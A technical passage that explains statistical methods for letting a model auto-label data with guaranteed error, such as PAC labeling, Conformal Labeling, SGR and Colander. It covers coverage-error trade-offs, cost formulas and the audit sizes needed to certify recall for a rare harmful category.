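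PAC labeling may compute thousands of bounds, but it needs no correction for their number because it can exceed the error tolerance *ε* only if the bound at one particular threshold fails. As the threshold is gradually lowered, let *t** be the first point at which the true dataset error exceeds *ε*. The location of *t** is unknown, but any method that stops before reaching it keeps the error within the tolerance. PAC labeling reaches *t** only if its bound there is at or below *ε*, and since the true error there is above *ε*, that bound has failed. Because the pool is fixed, *t** does not depend on which documents the team samples, so the ordinary guarantee for a single bound applies and the chance of this failure is at most *α*.

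Candès and colleagues also let the team check some documents more often than others. The method repeatedly draws a document from the pool, with every document equally likely on each draw. It then sends the document to an expert with a probability *π* that the team has chosen for that document. If the expert finds the model's label wrong, the mistake counts 1/*π* times. A document with *π* = 0.1 reaches an expert in only about a tenth of its draws, but a mistake on it counts ten times, so the estimate is still correct on average.

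The bound is tighter when *π* is higher for labels that are more likely to be wrong. In the running example of a million documents, the model confidently mislabels all 100 disguised ones. If the team gave confident labels a low *π*, experts would see even fewer of those mistakes, and each one they did see would change the estimate more. The guarantee would still hold, but the bound would be wider than with equal probabilities.

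To turn the sample into a bound, the team can use an exact method, which is valid for any sample size, or the usual normal approximation, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the measured rate. The approximation needs somewhat fewer human labels. On headlines about global warming, it left 32.15% of the labels to the model, compared with 28.09% for the exact method. But with a tolerance of 5%, the 95th percentile of dataset error across runs was 5.92%, and it was also slightly above 5% on the other four datasets. The approximation is particularly risky when mistakes are rare, because a sample with no mistakes has a measured rate and a standard error of zero, so the bound is also zero.

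The main tests used the exact method, with the tolerance and failure probability both set to 5%. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, labelled texts and stated its confidence, while an older image classifier labelled ImageNet. Candès and colleagues compared PAC labeling with fixed thresholds that accept every label with confidence above 90% or 95%. The table gives the share of the dataset that needed no expert label, followed by the dataset error. For PAC labeling, 95% of the 1,000 runs had an error no higher than the one shown.

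| Task | Error of the model alone | PAC labeling | Confidence above 90% | Confidence above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 18.62% | 18.12%, error 3.80% | 50.44%, error 7.07% | 2.65%, error 0.10% |
| Stance on global warming | 24.79% | 28.09%, error 4.57% | 62.51%, error 10.13% | 25.10%, error 0.83% |
| Political bias of articles | 37.72% | 13.79%, error 4.10% | 17.76%, error 2.95% | 8.35%, error 1.10% |
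| ImageNet | 21.69% | 59.64%, error 4.73% | 60.28%, error 3.15% | 52.79%, error 2.00% |

A fixed threshold of 90% exceeded the 5% error tolerance on misinformation and stance. On political bias and ImageNet, it saved more expert labels than PAC labeling and made fewer mistakes. PAC labeling needs experts to label a random sample, which includes many items the model had labelled correctly. But without checking a sample, a team could not have known whether the 90% threshold would stay within the tolerance on its task. A fixed threshold of 95% stayed within the tolerance on every task, but on misinformation it left almost all the labelling to experts.

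### Conformal Labeling

Huang and colleagues address the accepted-label error by treating each auto-label as a statistical test. They start by assuming that the model's label is wrong, and accept it only if the model is unusually confident compared with its confidence in the labels it got wrong on the validation sample.

Suppose the validation sample has *n* examples, and the model mislabelled *w* of them. For each document in the pool, the method counts how many of those *w* mistakes had a higher confidence score than the document. If the count is *k*, the document's p-value is

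*p* = (*k* + *U*) / (*w* + 1)

where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1, and a small adjustment deals with tied scores. A p-value near zero means that the model is more confident about this document than about nearly all of its known mistakes. Correctly labelled validation examples play no part in the p-value.

The next step is to set a cut-off for all *N* p-values at once. The standard tool is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one below a rising line. Used directly, it is far too cautious here. It was designed for tests in which most null hypotheses may be true, and it keeps the expected share of wrong acceptances below the target multiplied by the share of null hypotheses that are true. Here the null hypothesis is that a label is wrong, so if the model mislabels 6.6% of the pool, a target of 5% becomes in effect 0.33%.

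Huang and colleagues therefore divide the target by an estimate of the model's error rate, (*w* + 1) / (*n* + 1). The corrected rule accepts the *j* documents with the smallest p-values, for the largest *j* that satisfies

*N* × (*w* + 1) / (*n* + 1) × *p*₍ⱼ₎ / *j* ≤ *ε*

where *p*₍ⱼ₎ is the *j*-th smallest p-value. The first two factors estimate how many labels in the whole pool are wrong. Multiplying by the p-value estimates how many of these are among the accepted ones, and dividing by *j* turns that number into an error rate.

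Suppose the team with the ten checked documents has ten more to label. Five have scores above 0.81, three between 0.81 and 0.58, one between 0.58 and 0.51, and one below 0.51. The estimated number of wrong labels among them is 10 × 4/11, or about 3.6. If, for simplicity, *U* is ½ for every document, the p-values are 0.125 for the first five, 0.375 for the next three, and 0.625 and 0.875 for the last two. Accepting eight documents gives an estimated error of 3.6 × 0.375 / 8, or about 17%. Accepting nine gives about 25.3%, just over the tolerance, so the method accepts eight. PAC labeling would accept five.

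The proof starts from the scores of all the mistakes, in the validation sample and the pool together. If both sets are independent draws from the same distribution, a mistake in the pool is equally likely to have any rank among them. Its p-value is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the known theory of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure applies. It limits the expected error, for given numbers of mistakes, to the share of wrong labels in the pool multiplied by *ε* × (*n* + 1) / (*w* + 1). Averaging over the possible numbers of mistakes gives the theorem:

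expected accepted-label error ≤ [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺¹] × *ε*

Here *q* is the model's error rate on the whole distribution. The factor in square brackets is always below 1, so the expected error never exceeds *ε*. Huang and colleagues also prove that when the sample and the pool are both very large, no other cut-off on the same p-values accepts a larger share of the correct labels while keeping the expected error within *ε*.

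On 500 mathematics problems with a small Qwen3 model that was wrong 6.6% of the time, the standard procedure accepted 0.10% of the correct labels, while the corrected procedure accepted 94.75%. Huang and colleagues also ran SGR, with a failure probability of 20%. The table gives the share of labels each method accepted and the average error among the accepted labels.

| Task and model | Target | Error of the model alone | SGR | Conformal Labeling |
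|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP | 10% | 40.35% | 15.02%, error 4.87% | 29.94%, error 9.82% |
| Medical exam questions, Qwen3-32B | 10% | 33.44% | 15.68%, error 4.64% | 38.31%, error 9.93% |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-70B | 10% | 18.24% | 73.12%, error 7.67% | 80.11%, error 9.96% |
| 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 5% | 6.60% | 43.72%, error 1.83% | 93.10%, error 4.91% |
| Programming tasks, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 5% | 2.32% | 1.00%, error 0.59% | 100%, error 2.43% |

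Conformal Labeling accepted more labels than SGR in every row, partly because its guarantee is weaker. It only has to meet the error target on average, while SGR has to keep the error within the target in at least 80% of runs and so needs a margin below it.

The way SGR searches probably explains the last row. The validation sample for the programming tasks had 100 examples, so SGR runs seven trials. The first trial uses the top 50. Even if all 50 labels are right, the bound is 6.9%, above the 5% target. The search then moves to higher thresholds, as it did with the ten documents, and too few examples remain to meet the target. A threshold that accepted all 100 examples would have had a bound of 3.5% if every label was right, but SGR never tries it. A version of SGR that started from the lowest threshold might have closed much of the gap on this task.

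Conformal Labeling loses its advantage when the model changes between rounds. Huang and colleagues compared it with Colander, a 2024 version of threshold-based auto-labeling that also learns its own confidence score. In a single selection from the answers to the 500 mathematics problems, with a 5% error target, Conformal Labeling accepted 94.82% of the correct labels with an error of 4.89%, while Colander accepted 38.47% with an error of 2.18%. In the round-by-round test on handwritten digits, Conformal Labeling labelled 94.33% of the images but exceeded its 5% target, while Colander labelled 83.74% with an error of 3.45%. The theorem for Conformal Labeling covers only a single selection with a fixed model. Only the analysis by Vishwakarma and colleagues provides a theorem for the combined labels when the model is retrained between rounds, and that theorem requires a larger margin than the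 practical procedure uses.

### Assumptions about the data, the model and the experts

| Method | Data | Model | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGR | Validation examples are independent draws from the distribution of future inputs | Fixed before the check | Their labels define what counts as correct |
| Threshold-based auto-labeling | Validation examples are independent draws from the pool | Trains during the loop, from a known class of models | Always right |
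| PAC labeling | Any fixed pool, from which the method itself draws at random | Fixed before the check | Always right, also on the examples they label after escalation |
| Conformal Labeling | Validation sample and pool are independent draws from one distribution | Fixed before the check | Their labels define what counts as correct |

PAC labeling requires the weakest assumptions about the data. It treats the pool as fixed, so the documents can include near-copies or all come from one website. Zeng and colleagues had to recast PAC labeling as a two-stage procedure to compare it with their own method, because the original has no separate validation sample for setting a threshold that can be applied to new documents.

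For the other methods, a random draw from a large pool is close enough to independent draws. This is easy to arrange when a team has the whole pool at the start, and harder when documents keep arriving. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) points out that earlier guarantees, including that of PAC labeling, apply where the checked examples are representative of the unchecked ones. The paper studies the labelling of biological cells as they arrive, with experts reviewing a random part of the stream throughout. The random review supports one limit on the error over the whole stream and another on the error over the unreviewed cases.

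SGR, PAC labeling and Conformal Labeling also require the team to choose the confidence score without using the validation labels. If the team rewrites its instructions to the model until the results on the validation sample look good, it has fitted the model to that sample, and the measured error will be too low. Candès and colleagues avoid this in their work on scores by using a small labelled subset to adjust the scores and applying the adjustment only to the remaining data.

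All four methods depend on the experts' reference labels, because they count a mistake only where the reference label differs from the model's. Random expert errors mostly add noise or make the model look worse than it is. Errors that the experts share with the model are more serious. If an expert and the model both give a disguised document the same wrong label, the method counts the auto-label as correct.

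## The trade-off between coverage and error

Lowering the threshold lets the model label more of the pool, but the extra labels have lower confidence scores. A team can compare thresholds by plotting error against coverage. Each point on the curve shows, for one threshold, the share of the pool that scores at or above it (the coverage) and the share of those labels that are wrong (the accepted-label error).

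The ten checked documents from the previous section, three of them mislabelled, give a small curve of error against coverage. The last two columns of the table show what the error would be if the scores had put the same labels in two other orders. The three wrong labels come last in the ideal order, and first, fifth and eighth in the poor order.

| Lowest score accepted | Coverage | Error, actual order | Error, ideal order | Error, poor order |
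|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 40.0% |
| 0.81 | 60% | 16.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| 0.74 | 70% | 14.3% | 0% | 28.6% |
| 0.66 | 80% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.58 | 90% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| 0.51 | 100% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

The model is right on 70% of the documents in all three cases, so the three curves meet at full coverage. Ignoring any margin for chance, a 10% error limit would let the team accept five labels with the actual order, seven with the ideal order and none with the poor order.

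### Ranking and accuracy

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real curves with the ideal one, in which every correct label ranks above every wrong one. For a model with accuracy *a*, the ideal error at coverage *c* is

0 if *c* ≤ *a*, and 1 − *a*/*c* if *c* > *a*

For accuracy *a* and error tolerance *ε*, the maximum coverage is therefore *a* / (1 − *ε*), capped at 100%. The ranking determines how close a team can get to this maximum.

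The ranking can affect coverage far more than a small difference in accuracy does. Huang and colleagues ran Conformal Labeling with a 5% target on two language models' answers to the same 500 mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 6.20% of them wrong, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct got 6.60% wrong. The method accepted 47.56% of the DeepSeek model's answers and 93.10% of the Qwen3 model's, although it calculated the confidence score the same way for both.

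A test on ImageNet compared two scores for ranking the same labels. The classifier was wrong on about 27% of the photographs. With a 5% error target, Conformal Labeling accepted 63.87% of the correct labels when the score was the classifier's highest class probability. It accepted 11.83% when the score was an "energy" score, which combines the classifier's raw outputs for all classes. The error stayed just under the target with both scores.

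Huang and colleagues also prove that, for very large samples, the best possible score is the true probability that the label is correct, or any other score that puts the examples in the same order. Recalibration, a common remedy for overconfident models, therefore often does little for coverage. It adjusts the scores so that, for example, labels with a score of 90% are right about 90% of the time. If the adjustment is monotone, it keeps the documents in the same order. Squaring every score turns a threshold of 0.9 into 0.81, but the same documents lie above it. Recalibration does change the coverage if a team uses a fixed threshold, such as 95%, instead of setting one on a validation sample.

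Temperature scaling, the most widely used form of recalibration, divides a classifier's raw outputs by a constant *T* before converting them into probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot point out that this can reorder examples slightly, because the highest probability depends on the outputs for all the classes. With only two labels, however, the highest probability is

1 / (1 + exp(−*d*/*T*))

where *d* is the difference between the larger and the smaller raw output. It rises with *d* for every positive *T*, so temperature scaling leaves the ranking of a harmful-or-harmless labeller exactly as it was.

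### What separates a real curve from the ideal one

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap between the two curves to five causes:

- The data may be ambiguous, so that even a perfect model could not be sure of some labels.
- The model may be too simple to learn the task.
- The scores may rank some wrong labels above correct ones.
- The sample used to set the threshold and measure the error is finite.
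- Training may stop short of the best available model, or the new data may differ from the training data.

Their experiments, mostly on images, varied these causes separately. The curve was worse on photographs that human annotators had labelled inconsistently, and larger networks came closer to the ideal curve than small ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling made the probabilities much more accurate but hardly changed the gap. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because their predictions differ on some of the examples that a single network gets wrong with high confidence. The gap grew as the team distorted the test images more strongly.

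The paper also presents the sum of the five parts as an upper bound on the gap, but the published bound can fail. Suppose every document has a 40% chance of being harmful and a model labels them all harmful. At 40% coverage, the ideal error is zero and the real error is 60%, a gap of 60 percentage points. With unlimited data and perfect training, the published terms add up to only 40 points, because the term for the model's own limits is zero whenever the model labels a document harmful. The list is still a useful guide to what a team could improve, but its terms don't account exactly for the gap.

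### Learning a score for the purpose

Colander, the version of threshold-based auto-labeling that learns its own confidence score, attacks the ranking directly. Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pearls from Pebbles*, start from the problem a labelling team wants to solve, which is to find the score and thresholds that give the greatest coverage with an error of at most *ε*. Coverage and error both depend on whether each example is above or below a threshold, so they change in jumps, and the usual training methods need smooth quantities. Colander replaces each yes-or-no decision with a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold. It then minimises

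−(smoothed coverage) + *λ* × (smoothed error)

where *λ* sets how heavily errors count. The score itself comes from a small neural network that takes the last two layers of the labelling model as input. It can therefore use information that the final probabilities have lost.

Colander learns its confidence score on one part of the validation sample and sets the final threshold on the other, because a score looks too accurate on the examples used to learn it. In a single round on CIFAR-10, the labelling model was 55% accurate and the error tolerance was 5%. Using the model's ordinary probabilities, the system labelled 2.9% of the images, with an error of 10%. Using Colander's score, it labelled 50%, with an error of 3.4%. At that error, a perfect score could label about 57% of the images with a model this accurate.

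The next table gives coverage and error for the full round-by-round procedure, averaged over five runs with ordinary training and a tolerance of 5%.

| Dataset | Ordinary probabilities | Temperature scaling | Colander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 85.0%, error 4.1% | 94.2%, error 7.8% | 95.6%, error 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.0%, error 4.8% | 23.2%, error 7.3% | 78.5%, error 3.0% |
| News posts in 20 topics | 48.2%, error 6.0% | 60.7%, error 9.7% | 80.6%, error 2.5% |
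| Tiny-ImageNet | 32.6%, error 11.1% | 37.4%, error 16.3% | 59.2%, error 1.4% |

Temperature scaling raised coverage and error together, so it seems to have moved along the existing trade-off curve rather than improved it. Colander raised coverage on all four datasets and lowered the error on three. The comparison does not count the human work of labelling another 500 to 2,000 examples per dataset, which the team used to choose the settings for each method. Colander also needs examples of mistakes to train on. If its part of the validation sample contains no disguised document, nothing in training lowers the scores of such documents.

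### Corrections by group and repeated answers

A model can be overconfident about one kind of document and underconfident about another. Correcting each group separately can fix both problems, which a single correction for the whole pool cannot do. It also changes the ranking, because documents from different groups move past each other. Candès and colleagues use an algorithm called multicalibration, which sorts the checked examples in each group by their stated uncertainty, compares the average uncertainty in each band with the actual error rate, and shifts the scores by the difference. Because one example can belong to several groups, the algorithm repeats these steps until no difference exceeds a set tolerance.

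In a test on the political bias of news articles, GPT-4o labelled the articles and sorted them into five groups by how liberal or conservative their source was. The correction raised the share of articles that needed no expert label from 13.68% to 16.72%, and the error stayed below the 5% tolerance. The gain was modest but took little effort. For disguised documents, the team would first have to find a group that contains many of them and then check enough of its members.

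Another way to score a label is to have the model try the problem several times. The label is the most common answer, and the score is the share of attempts that gave it. Huang and colleagues compared this score with one based on the model's probabilities for each word or symbol in its least certain passages. On hard mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and a target of 2.5%, Conformal Labeling accepted 95.44% of the correct labels with the agreement score and 27.18% with the probability score.

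Part of that gain came from better labels. Taking the most common answer reduced the model's error from 8.87% to 6.24%, so this test, unlike the ImageNet test, does not isolate the effect of the ranking. The effect of accuracy is clearer with a related model that reasons at length. Repeated answers cut its error from 4.30% to 0.78%, well below the target, so the method accepted all of its labels.

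Asking a model for repeated answers multiplies the computation needed and reveals only mistakes that vary between attempts. If the model misreads a disguised document the same way every time, its answers will all agree and the mistake will go undetected.

### Choosing between models

If two models are good at different documents, a team can send each document to the more suitable one. The PAC router of Candès and colleagues learns to do this from a small set of documents with expert labels. Training a router to pick the model most likely to be right can waste expert time. If one model is always right but always gives low confidence scores, that router would choose it for every document, and every document would then go to an expert anyway because of the low scores.

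The PAC router instead minimises the number of documents sent to experts. This is harder to compute because the threshold depends on the router: if the router routes documents better, fewer confident labels are wrong and the threshold can be lower. Candès and colleagues use the same kind of smoothing as Colander, calculate how the threshold responds to a small change in the router, and include that response in each training step. After training, ordinary PAC labeling sets the actual threshold, so the error guarantee does not depend on how well the router was trained.

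On the political-bias articles, PAC labeling left 13.79% of the labels to the model when it used only GPT-4o, and 8.41% when it used only Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a router choosing between the two, it left 41.61% to the models, and the error stayed within the 5% tolerance. Routing may not explain the whole gain, because the system also learned a new uncertainty score along with the router, while the single-model runs used each model's stated confidence. Testing each model alone with a learned score would show how much the choice of model contributes.

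A cascade uses several models in sequence. A cheap model first labels the documents it is confident about, a stronger model judges the rest, and people review whatever is still in doubt. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, arrange language-model judges this way and guarantee a chosen level of agreement with human verdicts. A cascade is weakest at its first stage, because a harmful document that the cheap model confidently labels harmless never reaches the stronger model or a person.

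### What the labels cost

Higher coverage saves money only if the model is cheap enough. Candès and colleagues calculate the labelling cost from a price for each model and a price for the expert. For one model, the average cost per document is

coverage × *c*(model) + (1 − coverage) × *c*(expert)

Coverage here is the share of documents with no expert label, so the validation sample counts as expert work. The formula charges for the model only where its label is kept. That is correct if the team can tell from the document alone that it should go to an expert, which the router's learned score makes possible in principle. But if the confidence score comes from the model's own answer, the model has to label every document first, and the cost becomes

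*c*(model) + (1 − coverage) × *c*(expert)

Selective labelling is then cheaper than expert labelling only if coverage exceeds *c*(model) / *c*(expert).

The choice of formula can determine whether using a model appears to save money. In their test with prices, Candès and colleagues set an expert label at 1, a GPT-4o label at 0.25 and a Claude label at 0.075. At the 13.79% coverage that GPT-4o reached alone, the first formula gives a cost of 0.90 per document, a saving of 10%. The second gives 1.11, so leaving the model out would have been cheaper. By the first formula, a router that took prices into account saved more than twice as much as GPT-4o alone and more than three times as much as Claude alone.

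The same calculation for a cascade charges each stage only for the documents that reach it. If the cheap judge accepts a share *k*₁ of the pool and the strong judge accepts a share *k*₂ of what it receives, the cost per document is

*c*(cheap) + (1 − *k*₁) × *c*(strong) + (1 − *k*₁)(1 − *k*₂) × *c*(expert)

In the running example, people label 10,000 of a million documents. If a model label costs a tenth of a human one, the upper end of Pinterest's figure, running the model on all million documents costs as much as 100,000 human labels. Adding the 10,000 human labels brings the total to 110,000, excluding the validation sample. If a small classifier at a thousandth of the human price could settle 95% of the pool first, and the stronger model then passed the same 10,000 documents to people, the total would fall to 16,000.

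Increasing coverage further would save much less. With the single model, going from 99% to 100% coverage would cut the cost by 9%, but the team would lose all 900 harmful documents that people find.

### High coverage when the harmful category is rare

High coverage at a low error indicates a good model and a good ranking when the category is common, but may indicate neither when it is rare. Once a model's overall error is below the tolerance, the whole pool qualifies for automatic labelling, however badly the scores rank it. If fewer than 1% of examples are harmful, a labeller that calls everything harmless therefore reaches 100% coverage at a tolerance of 1%, and a better score could not increase that coverage.

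The curve therefore needs a second vertical axis for the miss rate. The running example gives only one point, at 99% coverage. The other rows below assume that the model would label every document harmless if nobody intervened, and that its scores rank the 100 disguised documents no lower than ordinary harmless ones, so the disguised documents are spread evenly among the 990,000 confident labels. The figures for the first 5,000 documents are also illustrative.

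| Escalated to people | Coverage | Harmful documents found | Dataset error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 500 | 0.05% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 99.5% | 800 | 0.02% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 900 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 109,000 | 89.1% | 910 | 0.009% | 9% |
| 505,000 | 49.5% | 950 | 0.005% | 5% |
| 901,000 | 9.9% | 990 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

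The error curve would lie almost flat along the bottom of a chart that runs from 0% to 1% error. The miss rate ranges from 0% to 100%, and most of its fall happens within a single percentage point of coverage. A team that looked only at the error would have no reason to stop at 99% coverage rather than 100%.

The second curve also has a sharp bend. At a minute per document, people find a harmful document about every 11 minutes among the first 10,000. Among the next 99,000 they find only ten, or one every 165 hours. Past the bend, raising the threshold is no better than reading the pool at random. A better ranking would help, but it would have to separate the disguised documents from the harmless ones they imitate.

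Two scores can be equally good on the first curve and as different as possible on the second. Suppose a model misses all 1,000 harmful documents and wrongly flags 2,000 harmless ones, and people have time to check 2,000 documents. One score sends them the 2,000 false alarms. Another sends them the 1,000 missed documents and half of the false alarms. Both give 99.8% coverage and leave 1,000 wrong labels, but the miss rate is 100% with the first score and 0% with the second. Colander's objective counts every wrong label equally, so it does not favour the second score. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that their analysis has the same limit and would need a new ideal curve if some mistakes were worse than others.

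Changing what the vertical axis measures can give rare categories more weight. *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* (N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues, 2026) sorts microscope images of diatoms, which are single-celled algae, into 759 classes, many with fewer than ten images. It chooses the threshold by macro-F1. A class's F1 score is high only if most images given its label belong to the class and most images of the class get that label. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores, so a rare species weighs as much as a common one. At a threshold of 0.934, the classifier labelled 66.2% of the test images with a macro-F1 of 99.01%. Without a threshold, its accuracy was 95% but its macro-F1 was 90.35%. The threshold came from a simple search and has no error guarantee.

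Rarity helped in this case. The classifier had seen few images of the rare species, so it was unsure about them and sent every test image of three such species to the experts. A disguised harmful document would not be sent to experts, because the model is confident that it belongs to the largest class, "harmless". Macro-F1 would still reveal the problem if the team knew all the true labels. Among the 990,000 auto-labels in the running example, the F1 score is almost 100% for "harmless" and zero for "harmful", so the average is about 50%. But a random check of 1,000 of those labels would include a disguised document only about one time in ten. The other nine times, the sample would contain no harmful documents and the check would find no errors.

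## How many human labels a rare category needs

When people check 1,000 random auto-labels in the running example, they usually find no errors, although 100 labels in the full set are wrong. A check that finds no errors limits how many can remain, but for a rare category the limit is loose unless people read a very large number of documents.

### When a check finds no errors

If a share *p* of the labels is wrong and experts check *n* of them at random, the chance that all *n* are correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

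(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 checks without an error, up to 3% of the labels may be wrong, and after 1,000 checks, up to 0.3%. A different confidence level changes only the constant, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* points out for small medical trials. At 99% confidence, the constant is 4.6 instead of 3.

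Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications in their first series of keyhole operations. Drug regulators use it for side effects that no patient had in a trial. The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

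When a check of *n* labels finds no errors, no valid method can give a 95% upper bound on the error rate below about 3/*n*. If the true error rate were just under that value, a check of *n* labels would still find no errors slightly more than 5% of the time. A method that gave a smaller bound after such checks would be wrong too often for 95% confidence.

### When it finds one or more

If the experts find *k* errors, the exact bound is the error rate at which there would be a 5% chance of finding *k* or fewer. This is the Clopper-Pearson binomial bound, which selection with guaranteed risk calculates at each threshold it tries. With *k* = 0, it reduces to the formula for a clean check. The table shows how many checks bring the bound below 10% or 1%.

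| Errors found | Checks for a bound below 10% | Checks for a bound below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 773 |
| 5 | 103 | 1,049 |

A team that plans 29 checks and finds an error cannot just continue to 46, because the bound assumes that the number of checks was fixed beforehand. Adding checks only after a bad result gives the team a second chance to pass, which raises the probability of a wrong conclusion above 5%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) therefore requires a separate proof for any audit whose size depends on the labels already revealed.

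### Finding harmful documents at random

To bound the miss rate, the checks in the table must be on a random sample of all the harmful documents in the pool. An error is then a harmful document labelled harmless in the finished dataset. Nobody has a list of the harmful documents, so experts have to read random documents until they find enough harmful ones. At a prevalence of 0.1%, they read about 1,000 documents for each harmful one, and a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.

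| Prevalence | Documents read to find 29 harmful ones | Documents read to find 299 harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 290 | 2,990 |
| 1% | 2,900 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 29,000 | 299,000 |

At a minute per document, showing that the miss rate is below 10% takes about 480 hours in the running example, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. The sample for the 1% threshold would include almost a third of the pool and almost a third of the harmful documents, so an exact calculation for a finite pool lowers that requirement a little, to about 258,000 documents.

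These figures are averages and assume that the labelling process missed none of the harmful documents in the sample. A random sample of 29,000 documents will contain fewer than 29 harmful ones almost half the time. To be 95% sure of finding 29, the team would need to read about 38,000. The true miss rate also needs to be well below the limit the team wants to prove. If the true rate is 5%, the process will miss at least one of 29 harmful documents 77% of the time, so the team would usually fail to show that the rate is below 10%.

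Bounding the false alarm rate takes far fewer human labels than bounding the miss rate. A random sample of 1,000 documents contains about 999 harmless ones, and if the automatic labeller marks none of them "harmful", the false alarm rate is below about 0.3%. The same sample gives almost no information about the miss rate.

### Bounds that fall to zero

The normal approximation that Candès and colleagues offer for PAC labeling gives an error bound of zero when the checked sample contains no errors, because the sample's standard deviation is then zero. The safety margins in threshold-based auto-labeling and Colander have the same weakness.

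The next table compares the normal approximation with the exact bound, both at 95% confidence, for 1,000 checks.

| Errors found | Measured error | Normal approximation | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.26% | 0.47% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.87% | 1.05% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.73% | 2.89% |

The approximation is slightly too low when a sample contains 20 errors, but when it contains none, the approximation is zero and would justify any tolerance. Suppose a team uses it in PAC labeling with a tolerance of 0.05%, and its model labels every document harmless when 0.1% are harmful. The error rate is twice the tolerance, yet 37% of random samples of 1,000 documents contain no harmful ones, and in each of those cases the team accepts every label. The method is supposed to fail at most 5% of the time. The approximation is valid for large samples, but when errors are rare,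 the sample must be large enough to contain a fair number of them. The exact "betting" bound that Candès and colleagues used in their main tests stays above zero even when the sample contains no errors.

Conformal Labeling has a different problem with clean checks. It normally compares the confidence of each label with the model's confidence in its known mistakes. If there are no known mistakes, Huang and colleagues explain, the p-value of each label is just a random number between 0 and 1, so the confidence scores no longer influence which labels the method accepts. With *n* clean checks, *N* labels and a target of *ε*, the condition for accepting the *j* labels with the smallest p-values simplifies to

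*p*₍ⱼ₎ ≤ *ε* × (*n* + 1) × *j* / *N*

With 99 checks and a target of 1%, *ε* × (*n* + 1) equals 1. The method then accepts all *N* labels in the pool, because doing so only requires the largest p-value to be at most 1, which is always true. But by the rule of three, up to 3% of the labels could be wrong after 99 clean checks.

Huang and colleagues tested this case on programming tasks with a model that was right 99.39% of the time, looking only at runs in which the validation sample contained no errors. The method accepted 1.73% of the correct labels with 50 checks and 41.78% with 90. With 100 checks it accepted everything, and 1.56% of the accepted labels were wrong, against a target of 1%. These figures fit a benchmark of 164 tasks with a single wrong answer. If that answer is not among the 100 checked tasks, it is one of the remaining 64, which is 1.56% of them.

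The guarantee still holds, because it limits the average error over all possible validation samples, including those that contain mistakes. But it is of little use for a rare category. In the running example, a random sample of 99 documents has a 91% chance of containing no harmful ones. With an error target of 1%, Conformal Labeling would then accept all the labels from a model that marks every document harmless.

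### Auditing the 990,000 automatic labels

People have already read the 10,000 escalated documents in the running example and found 900 harmful ones. Any misses must therefore be among the 990,000 auto-labelled documents, which is why Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend auditing only auto-labelled documents. Compared with sampling from all 1,000,000 documents, this saves only 1% of the audit reading at 99% coverage, but it would save half at 50% coverage.

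Suppose the team checks 5,000 of the auto-labels, which takes 83 hours. It finds none of the 100 disguised documents about 60% of the time. By the rule of three, the misses could then be up to 3/5,000 of 990,000, or about 594. To turn this number into a limit on the miss rate, the team compares it with the number of harmful documents that people found. The recall, which is 100% minus the miss rate, is at least

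found / (found + possible misses) = 900 / (900 + 594) ≈ 60%

The true recall is 90%. If the audit does find disguised documents, the recall it can certify is even lower.

| Misses found in 5,000 checks | Chance of this result | Possible misses in the pool | Recall certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | about 590 | 60% |
| 1 | 30% | about 940 | 49% |
| 2 | 8% | about 1,250 | 42% |

The calculation uses the actual number of harmful documents found. If people had read only a sample of the escalated documents, the team would also need a lower bound on that number and would have to split the 5% chance of failure between the two bounds.

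Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that a smarter audit could not reduce the reading by much if it has to work wherever the misses are. Suppose the auditors pass a pool with no misses after reading *T* of its *N*₀ auto-labelled documents. If someone had planted *m* harmful documents at random in that pool, the auditors would have found one with probability at most *mT*/*N*₀. Otherwise they would have read the same documents, seen the same labels and passed the pool. If the auditors must pass a pool with *m* misses at most 5% of the time and a pool with none at least 95% of the time, *T* must average at least 0.9 × *N*₀/*m*.

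The table applies this to the running example, with 900 harmful documents found.

| Recall to certify | Misses to rule out | Random checks needed, if none finds a miss | Least that any audit needs, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 226 or more | 13,000 | 3,900 |
| 90% | 101 or more | 29,000 | 8,800 |
| 99% | 10 or more | 256,000 | 89,000 |

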